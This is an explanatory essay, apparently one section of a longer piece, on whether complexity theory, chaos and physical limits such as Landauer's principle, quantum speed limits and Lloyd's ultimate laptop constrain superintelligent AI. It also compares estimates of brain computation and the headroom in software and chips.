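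The theorem also applies only to programs that add and multiply. Ordinary programs can inspect individual bits as well, which might make them more powerful. As an example of the difference, Fortnow notes that one can test whether an algebraic calculation always comes out as zero by putting in random numbers, but testing whether a logical formula is always false is as hard as 3-SAT. VP ≠ VNP therefore leaves P versus NP open.

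No later discovery can overturn VP ≠ VNP, but many limits that people cite against AI are only assumptions, which could prove true or false. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or of the unique games conjecture, which implies that good approximations are also hard to guarantee for many problems. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either of them soon. In October 2026, AI refuted SETH and proved the unique games conjecture. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes the batch of 722 manuscripts that included the proof of the unique games conjecture.

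### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, relies on an assumption of this kind in its claimed proof by contradiction that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn.

1. Suppose that an efficient method M takes examples of what people do in various situations and finds a program, below a given size, that behaves like them.
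2. Take a problem that theorists have already shown to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. It supplies examples labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which.
3. Give these examples to M as if they were records of human behaviour, and test the program that M produces on new examples. If it predicts well, a perfect program exists. If it does no better than chance, none does.
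4. M has now solved an NP-hard problem efficiently. Nearly all theorists believe that this is impossible, so M cannot exist.

In the proof, M only has to find a program that beats random guessing by a small margin, so one cannot answer van Rooij and colleagues by saying that an AI system needs only to approximate human behaviour.

The mistake, which Guerzhoy found, is in the third step. M worked on records of human behaviour, but the first step doesn't imply that it would work on the very different examples in the second. Replacing "human behaviour" with "digits" throughout the four steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to read handwritten digits, although machines have read them for decades.

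Guerzhoy also described two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour before they could show that learning it is hard. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of any learning method to find some patterns more easily than others, because a method can fail on arbitrary data and still succeed on the patterns that people produce. Even a repaired proof would depend on the assumption in the fourth step, which the refutation of ETH does not disprove but which nobody has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that no theorem shows that human behaviour is easy to learn either.

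### Prediction in chaotic systems

Unlimited computing time would still not make everything predictable, because forecasts also depend on how precisely people can measure the present. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an initial error δ grows to δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can accept, Δ, which happens after a time

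T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the wind to within 1 kilometre an hour and can accept an error of 32 kilometres an hour can forecast ten days ahead, because the error takes five doublings to grow that large. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add (1/λ) ln 1,000, or about 20 days. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

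The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who helped found the study of chaos in the 1960s, argued that the real atmosphere may be even less predictable than this. Errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the one before. Even a superintelligence might then be unable to make detailed forecasts more than a few weeks ahead, however good its instruments were. Averages are easier to predict. For example, next January in London will be colder than next July.

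Forecasters in 2026 were still well short of this bound. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compared the model's forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and storm strength about as well.

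If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error by a factor of √2, or about 29 percent, extends a useful forecast by one day. But forecasts also go wrong because the model of the atmosphere is imperfect, which the formula leaves out. AI can reduce model error without any new satellites, and much of the improvement probably came from this.

### Worst cases and useful answers

A worst-case limit applies to programs that must be right about every input, which few users need. The standard programs for 3-SAT guess a value for one variable, follow the consequences until two conditions conflict, record a new condition that prevents the same conflict, and go back to an earlier guess. They would run practically forever on some formulas, but they often solve formulas from industry, sometimes with millions of variables, even though the table above suggests that a thousand would be hopeless.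 Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that students who want to encounter a hard problem now have to look for one.

He makes an exception for breaking codes. Cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in the typical case, and a superintelligence might fail at those as well. But cryptographers also rely on assumptions, because nobody has proved that any such problem is hard enough.

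Many tasks also don't need the best possible answer. If each 3-SAT condition involves three different variables and a coin toss sets each variable, a given condition fails only when all three of its tosses go the wrong way, which has a probability of 1/8. Random guessing therefore satisfies 87.5 percent of the conditions on average. Theorists have also proved limits on approximation. If the unique games conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution to Vertex Cover that is much smaller than twice the minimum size, unless P = NP. An algorithm without such a guarantee may still come much closer to the minimum on real networks.

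In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming any conjecture, that the time needed to compute perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof does not rule out strong but imperfect play on a standard board, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion that way.

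## Limits derived from the laws of physics

The theorems about computation count a program's steps, but they don't account for the energy a step uses or limit how fast a machine can take it. Physics does both, because a real computer has to store each bit (a 0 or a 1) in matter or radiation, and changing a bit takes time and often energy. Physicists can work out some of these limits without knowing what future computers will look like. Lloyd (1999) did so for a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, using little more than the speed of light and the constants in the laws of heat, quantum mechanics and gravity.

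### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing a bit must give off heat. Consider a memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. An engineer can do this by removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half is free. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work. At a constant temperature T, the work is

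W = kT ln(V / ½V) = kT ln 2

where V is the volume of the box and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. All of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, it comes to about 2.87 × 10^−21 joules, the figure that *Dissipative Learning* (2026) gives.

The same minimum applies to any kind of memory. Erasing a bit reduces its two possible states to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. This argument applies when the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the surroundings have a single temperature. Resetting a bit whose value the engineer already knows need not release any heat.

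*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) cites two experimental tests, by Bérut and colleagues in 2012 and Jun and colleagues in 2014. Both used a microscopic bead in liquid in place of the gas molecule. Bérut's group used a laser to create two neighbouring traps and then forced the bead into one of them, whichever it had started in. As they did this more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there. Jun's group found the same minimum with greater precision. In a control experiment, they moved the bead in similar ways without reducing the number of possible states, and the energy required approached zero. Single runs can require less than kT ln 2, because the random motion of the liquid sometimes helps, but the average does not fall below it. These experiments confirm the principle for single bits erased slowly, under conditions very different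 from those in a working chip.

Landauer's limit applies to operations that lose information, and many calculations lose none. Lloyd points out that a logical operation need not dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, and that the contrary claim, which folklore attributes to John von Neumann, does not appear in his collected works. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so its input can be worked out from its output and it need not give off heat. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, and the 0 alone is not enough to tell which pair went in.

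### How fast energy can compute

A second limit concerns speed. In quantum mechanics, two states are orthogonal if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs a minimum time to get from one state to an orthogonal one, and that this time depends on the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

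1. Write the starting state as a combination of states with definite energies E_n and weights p_n. The weights add up to 1.
2. Over time, each part only changes phase, at the rate E_n/ħ. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ). The two are orthogonal when S(t) = 0.
3. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the parts gives Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S, where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S.
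4. When S = 0, both parts are zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ). The time t is therefore at least πħ/(2E).

A system with average energy E above its ground state can change from one state to a fully distinguishable one at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, or about 6 × 10^33 times for each joule. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) shows that only a system that swings between two energy levels reaches this rate. A machine that runs through a long series of different states can go at most half as fast. Dividing the same energy among N processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each would run at 1/N of the speed.

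By Margolus and Levitin's theorem, one kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy (mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules) could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second, a quarter of the later figure. He relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that physicists have largely disputed his treatment. His number was reasonable, but the theorem supports a limit of roughly that size much better than his argument does.

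The theorem limits computing only under the further assumption that each operation brings the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer that breaks this assumption. Its internal clock holds a broad wave that covers a large share of the program's steps at once and moves along the program. The wave always overlaps heavily with its position a moment before, so the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many operations the program contains. Operations per second per joule therefore grow in proportion to the program's length, without limit. Jordan adds idle steps at both ends so that the wave starts before any work has begun and finishes after nearly all of it is done. In his worked example, a final measurement gives the completed result with a probability of at least 88 percent.

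Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that deriving a limit also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals travel. His design needs a clock with one quantum bit for every step, so longer programs need bigger machines. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives a limit on operations from the theorem, and adds that quantum computers reach it if one counts only the energy that drives their gates. The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is therefore a limit for machines that compute by moving between orthogonal states. It is probably a good guide for other machines, but it has not been proved for all of them.

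### Memory and distance

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information an object can hold. For an object of radius R and total energy E, the maximum number of bits is

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Bekenstein reasoned from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. If an object held more information than this, dropping it into a black hole could remove more entropy from the world than the hole gained by growing, and total entropy would fall. The argument assumes that the second law applies to black holes and that the object's own gravity is weak.

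The last limit is the speed of light, c. A signal needs at least d/c to cross a distance d, or about one nanosecond for every 30 centimetres. If a computer takes a billion steps a second and every part needs the result of the previous step from every other part, it cannot be more than about 30 centimetres across. In a larger computer running at the same speed, the work has to be divided so that distant parts can run for more than one step without each other's results.

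### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its speed is the 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second already worked out. Its memory is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2, and he estimated this by supposing that all of the energy takes the form of light in thermal equilibrium, for which

E = π²V(kT)^4 / (15ħ³c³)

With an energy E of 9 × 10^16 joules and a volume V of 0.001 cubic metres, the temperature T is 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. Light at this temperature has an entropy of 4E/(3T), or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. The estimate leaves out other kinds of particles, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the entropy only tenfold. Light crosses the laptop in a third of a nanosecond, and in that time each bit can flip more than eight billion times. The laptop would therefore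 suit work that splits into many separate parts.

Nobody could build the "ultimate laptop" that Lloyd describes. An ordinary laptop is slow partly because nearly all of its energy is in the form of mass, and releasing that energy means turning all of the matter into radiation. The memory would then look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang", as Lloyd puts it, and the designer would have to control every part of it exactly.

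Cooling the laptop would be equally impractical. Even a computer that erases nothing on purpose makes errors, and correcting an error means getting rid of a bit. Lloyd calculated that the laptop's surface could radiate these bits away only if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong. Even then, the laptop would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would have to be supplied with energy equivalent to its entire mass several times every nanosecond.

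He also considered two other ways to use the same kilogram.

| | Ordinary matter | Ultimate laptop | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^40 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Memory (bits) | 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

One of Lloyd's designs for a one-kilogram computer stores one bit in each atomic nucleus and uses the ordinary electrical forces between particles for logic. It needs no explosion, but getting data in and out would still be hard, since reading even 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits a second would take more than 3,000 years. Another design compresses the whole kilogram into a black hole with a radius of about 10^−27 metres. Signals would cross the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it could run computations in which every step depends on the last. It would evaporate after roughly 10^−19 seconds and some 10^32 operations. Whether anyone could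 program it or read the answer depends on a theory of quantum gravity, which Lloyd did not have.

### A data centre and a planet

A data centre that uses one gigawatt is a more sober case. If it ran at Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin, it could erase

10^9 / (2.87 × 10^−21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^29

bits a second. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a formula that subtracts the losses on the way. Suppose that 90 percent of the power gets through the transformers and wiring, that cooling takes a fifth of what remains, and that half of the rest does useful switching. The site then has 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36 percent of its power left for computing, enough to erase 1.3 × 10^29 bits a second.

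Suppose also that each floating-point operation erases 1,000 bits. The site could then do more than 10^26 FLOP a second, which by Aguirre's estimate is enough to train a leading model of early 2025 in about a second. Today's chips are very far from Landauer's limit, and no known design would reach it at that speed.

Refrigerating the computer would not raise the figure. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin gives off only a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to surroundings at 300 kelvin. With the original joule, that makes 100 joules, so the total energy per bit is again kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. A cold computer saves energy only where its surroundings are also cold, as in deep space.

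More power and more chips would make the machine larger, and signals, which cannot travel faster than light, would take longer to cross it. Crossing a machine the size of the Earth would take at least 42 milliseconds, even straight through the middle. A processor running at a billion steps a second would complete 42 million steps in that time. Two processors on opposite sides could exchange a question and an answer only about 12 times a second. Such a machine could still test millions of drug molecules at once, but a long chain of reasoning would run faster in one small region, with the rest of the machine left for other work. The machine could still count as a superintelligence under the definition that Genewein and colleagues give, even though it could not work as a single fast unit.

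### Computing without erasing

The data centre's limit applies only to erasure, and in 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that any computation can be done without erasing information. The computer first runs the program while keeping a record of everything it would normally erase. It copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the program backwards, which returns the record to its blank state. No step merges two states into one, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat. Lloyd describes each gate as drawing energy from a battery and then returning it. Engineers have built electronic circuits of this kind that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones.

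The method takes about twice as many steps, because it runs the program forwards and then backwards. It also needs more memory. A program that takes 10^15 steps and saves one bit at each step needs 125 terabytes for the record alone.

A computation also has to run slowly to give off little heat. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that heat reaches zero only if the computation takes infinitely long. In an idealised circuit, the heat per operation falls in proportion to the speed, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed gives off a tenth of the heat per operation and uses a hundredth of the power. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then run 100 times as many circuits and do ten times as much work. But its owner would have to buy 100 times as many chips, and a task that cannot be split up would take ten times as long.

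Even a reversible computer must release some heat to correct errors. Correcting a wrong bit means erasing the information about what went wrong, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. If one operation in a million produced such an error, the minimum would average a millionth of kT ln 2 per operation. This heat matters more in faster and hotter machines, such as Lloyd's laptop.

Preparing blank memory also takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a machine that copies n bits of information about the world into a register full of zeros. The copying is reversible and can give off as little heat as one likes, but someone had to prepare the zeros, and the machine has to erase the register before filling it again. Reversible computing can postpone the heat from erasure for as long as there is fresh memory, but a machine with a fixed amount of memory eventually has to give off that heat.

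### Intelligence per joule

Several recent papers try to go further and limit intelligence itself by energy. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power by its score on a weighted set of tasks. To get a minimum for this ratio, Perrier assumes that the score I can never exceed αN, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. Since each of those operations costs at least kT ln 2, a system that runs for a time τ must have

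power / I ≥ F kT ln 2 / (ατ)

where F, which is at least 1, measures how much the hardware wastes.

Only α in this formula is specific to intelligence, and Perrier does not derive a value for it. The argument for linking intelligence to irreversibility is that planning means imagining several futures and then discarding or merging them. But Bennett's method can also run a planning program and clear away the discarded futures without erasing them. A better algorithm may also get the same score with far fewer operations, which would mean a different α. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversibility is an assumption and that it is unclear how generally it holds.

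*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) examines how much a system can gain from knowing the structure of a class of problems. It proves that k bits of information about the class can speed up the work by a factor of at most about 2^k. A table of stored answers doesn't count as knowledge of the structure, because it doesn't help with new problems. The proof assumes that without this information the solver has to search through all possible programs, a search that doubles with each extra bit of program length.

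The system also has to use at least kT ln 2 of energy to encode each bit of this knowledge, and so has to use the knowledge for long enough to make up for that energy. But encoding one hundred bits at room temperature would take a minimum of only 3 × 10^−19 joules, and could permit a speed-up of 2^100, or about 10^30. If this is the right model of learning, the energy needed to store knowledge hardly limits what a machine can gain from it. Finding the knowledge may take vastly more energy, and the theorem sets no useful limit on that amount.

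Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures of intelligence instead of a single score. They are how many bits a system learns about its environment per joule and how many bits of control it has per joule. A robot that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control, whether the outcomes are important or trivial. Landauer's principle limits learning to 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at 300 kelvin. This limit holds only if the system reuses its memory and returns to the same statistical state after each cycle, and if the energy total includes the energy needed to prepare any blank memory it receives. The number of bits also depends on which facts about the environment count and how finely one measures them.

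Their worked example shows how much depends on such choices. They compare two versions of the language model Pythia, with 410 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits to encode each token, which is a word or part of a word, and the larger one needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. But the saving is proportional to the amount of text, so with a trillion tokens the same two models would gain 100 bits per joule, although neither had learned anything more. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the result depends on conventions, and they intend it for comparing systems under the same rules. It is also a different quantity from the one that Landauer's principle limits, so dividing 0.1 by 3.5 × 10^20 would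 not show how far Pythia is from Landauer's limit.

Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, claim a stricter limit, under which conveying any bit of information without loss requires at least kT ln 2 of energy. Their derivation starts from a minimum for energy multiplied by time and then replaces it with kT ln 2. This substitution is invalid because kT ln 2 is an energy, which is a different physical quantity. The conclusion also conflicts with the reversible copying that Takahashi and Hayashi describe.

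Jafari and colleagues use energy to ask whether AI that improves itself could reach infinite capability in a finite time. They write the limit on growth as

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × σ × (bits erased per second)

Here I is capability, Φ describes how existing capability speeds up further improvement, and σ is the most capability a system can gain per erased bit. A limit on power also limits how fast the system can erase bits. Under that limit, if Φ grows no faster than I, capability grows at most exponentially and stays finite at any finite time. But if Φ grows like I², the formula allows capability to become infinite in a finite time, even at constant power. A power limit therefore rules out runaway growth only under an assumption about Φ, and the laws of physics determine neither Φ nor σ.

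### From operations to capability

All of these attempts need a factor that converts physical operations into capability, and no law of physics provides one. The factor can vary enormously with the algorithm. If Lloyd's laptop tried every combination of values in a 3-SAT problem, using one operation for each, it could solve a problem with about 193 variables in a year. Ordinary computers with better programs often solve industrial problems with millions of variables. For other tasks, such as noughts and crosses, extra operations add almost no capability.

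The physical limits leave room for vastly more computation than people or present machines perform, but they don't show what a machine could achieve with it. They therefore support a narrower claim than the third premise needs. Genewein and colleagues call the question of how computing power translates into capability "hard to answer". They think scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the test results of existing systems, can give some insight, though these curves sometimes break down.

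## Estimates of how far present machines are from the physical limits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single modern AI chip can draw more than 1,000 (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*). If thinking is a physical process, then some arrangement of matter can do everything people do mentally on about 20 watts, because the brain already does. To compare the brain with a computer, researchers have to estimate its work in FLOP, since nobody can measure that directly.

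### How much the brain computes

The most careful attempt is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods:

- Estimate the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. For example, if 10^14 connections between neurons each pass on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10^15 FLOP a second.
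- Take a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Divide the brain's power by the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 20 watts can pay for at most 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second.
- Use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate as evidence of how much they compute.

Carlsmith relies most on the first method, which suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second would be enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. These estimates are of what would be enough with the right software, so the minimum could be lower. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

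Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 matches the brain's arithmetic but uses 35 times the power. At the low end of his range, the brain is less efficient than the chip, and at the high end it is about 3,500 times as efficient. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, which Carlsmith's figures leave out.

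The same estimate implies how much computation it takes to educate a person. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

One objection is that evolution did much of the brain's learning in advance, so counting only a lifetime leaves out most of what that learning required. This matters a great deal for predicting how hard it will be to find an equally good learning method, but less for a physical limit, because every child shows that the method, once it exists, can run within one lifetime.

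### Why the brain is unlikely to be the maximum

Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, under constraints that don't apply to a data centre. A baby's skull, for example, has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas the H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light in optical fibre. Counting cycles exaggerates the difference, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs at once. But a machine that ran the brain's computation 1,000 times as fast would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

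Human brains are roughly the same size and use roughly the same power, yet some people can do mathematics that others never manage, so small differences in design matter. The first species on Earth able to do science only had to be clever enough to start, so it would be a coincidence if it were also close to the physical limit of intelligence.

The brain is near the maximum only if evolution found almost the best possible way to learn, and if greater size, speed and memory and better teaching would add very little. That could be true of particular tasks, such as following speech in a quiet room. It is much harder to believe of science or engineering, where people already gain from working in larger groups and writing things down. The brain may well be close to the maximum ability *per joule*, but a machine supplied by a power station doesn't need to be as efficient.

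### An estimate of the whole distance

The research organisation Forethought estimates how far present machines are from the physical limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. The note considers how far effective compute could grow if AI improved its own software, designed better chips and built more of them. It deliberately ignores human constraints such as regulation.

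| Source of growth | Starting point | Assumed limit | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Learning 10^5 times less efficient than a person's | Learning 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than a person's | 12 |
| Chip technology | 10^13 FLOP per joule | 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity | 10–30% of an energy supply 3,000 times as large | 5 |
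| Chip production with all the Sun's output | The same | A billion times more again | 14 |

The software line starts from a future model that Forethought called GPT-6. Training it would take 10^29 FLOP if training compute grew as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did between OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is 10^5 times the 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would save five orders of magnitude of compute. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their teaching material could be much better, and evolution, as a blind search, probably missed better algorithms. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

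For chips, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover the intermediate steps. The limit is therefore 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about three million times the present 10^13.

AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000, so production could grow 300,000-fold in all. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times as much would be around a third of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. The 3,000-fold increase is therefore an extreme upper figure that no plausible building programme would come close to.

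The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Better software alone gives 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology give 18, and all three give 23 on Earth or 32 with the Sun's whole output.

### Redoing the software figure

The figure of 10^29 FLOP was far too high for the models of 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Using 10^26 instead shrinks the gap between the model and a human lifetime from five orders of magnitude to two. The software range becomes 6 to 12, with a midpoint of 9, and the totals fall to 15, 20 and 29.

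In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may be exceptions that used more computation in training, and considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. That figure would move the midpoint only to about 9.5. The estimate of the brain's computation affects the result more, as the same calculation shows for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

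| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a lifetime | Software range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 8 to 14 | 11 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 6 to 12 | 9 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 4 to 10 | 7 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0 to 6 | 3 |

The drop from 12 to 9 reflects a change in the starting point and leaves the physical ceiling where it was. Forethought's best possible learner would still need 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP to learn what a person learns in a lifetime. How to interpret the drop depends on how good today's models are. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP already matches a person, engineers have found part of the software gain that Forethought expected from the future, and less remains. If it still falls short, matching a person with present methods would take more than 10^26 FLOP, and the gap is wider than two orders of magnitude.

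The added four to ten orders of magnitude are the weakest part of the estimate, because no measurement supports them. At the low end of that range, training would take 10^20 operations, which an H100 performs in about 28 hours. A perfect learning method could conceivably train a model fully on one chip in that time. At the high end, training would take 10^14 operations, or a tenth of a second on the same chip, which is very hard to believe, so the high end deserves little weight.

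Some critics expect much smaller gains from software. They argue that most methods that save computation at one scale stop helping when models grow by many orders of magnitude, and that the long-run gain is only about 1.5-fold a year, half the factor that Genewein and colleagues use. If they are right, software may improve efficiency by only a few more orders of magnitude, and past gains are a poor guide to how many.

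Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses the opposite pattern, in which methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. The software margin then depends on the size of the run. Many of the methods that make a huge run efficient would be useless to a machine that had to learn everything from 10^20 FLOP. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for rapid self-improvement through software alone, but guesses that the effect is small because AI companies probably remeasure their progress every few months, at close to the scale they are using.

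### What is left in present chip technology

The chip estimate is on firmer ground, because engineers can measure what each part of a chip consumes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, worked out how far the present technology could go. CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's processors. In their model, the energy for one operation has two parts:

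E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first part is the heat from switching N transistors, each of which releases Q. The second is the energy needed to charge N wires of average length L to a voltage V, where C is the charge a metre of wire holds per volt. Ho and colleagues leave out the current that leaks through idle transistors, after calculating that it could become negligible.

They looked for the lowest plausible value of each quantity. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, so N is at least 30. N could be as high as 3,000 because real chips also need transistors to control the work. Heat would randomly flip a switch that operated just above the Landauer limit, so making it reliable raises Q by another factor of 10 to 100. At the middle of their ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^−17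 joules per operation, so better transistors alone would save at most half the energy.

Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry, so the 16-bit equivalent is 2.9 × 10^14, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is around a factor of five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take 21 years.

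Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude for the current kind of chip comes from this result. The other four orders of magnitude in its estimate assume that engineers move to a different technology. Even with the most favourable values for the transistors and no energy at all for the wires, the model of Ho and colleagues allows only about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule, so conventional circuits cannot reach the 3 × 10^19 in Forethought's table. Their limit does not cover reversible circuits, computing with light, or designs that calculate inside the memory, any of which might do better. The 200-fold margin is therefore a practical limit on one technology, although every step of the calculation uses physics.

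### Waste heat

All the electricity computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, shedding this heat will become AI's main bottleneck within decades, ahead of data and money. They note that solar and wind power redirect heat the Sun would deliver anyway, while fossil fuels and nuclear reactors add new heat. They warn that the climate might tip suddenly instead of warming smoothly, but they do not quantify the limit.

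Warming the Earth by one degree would take roughly 1.9 × 10^15 watts of new heat, about 100 times the power humanity uses today. This estimate follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates about 1.2 × 10^17 watts at an average of 255 kelvin. Warming it by one degree multiplies that output by (256/255)^4, an increase of 1.6 percent. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would reduce the heat needed.

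Forethought estimates that AI alone would use between 1 and 3 × 10^15 watts if production were confined to Earth. If nuclear power supplied it, the waste heat would warm the planet by 0.5 to 1.6 degrees before feedbacks, and the rest of the enlarged economy would add several times as much. Solar power would avoid most of this warming, but dark panels would still absorb sunlight that pale desert would have reflected.

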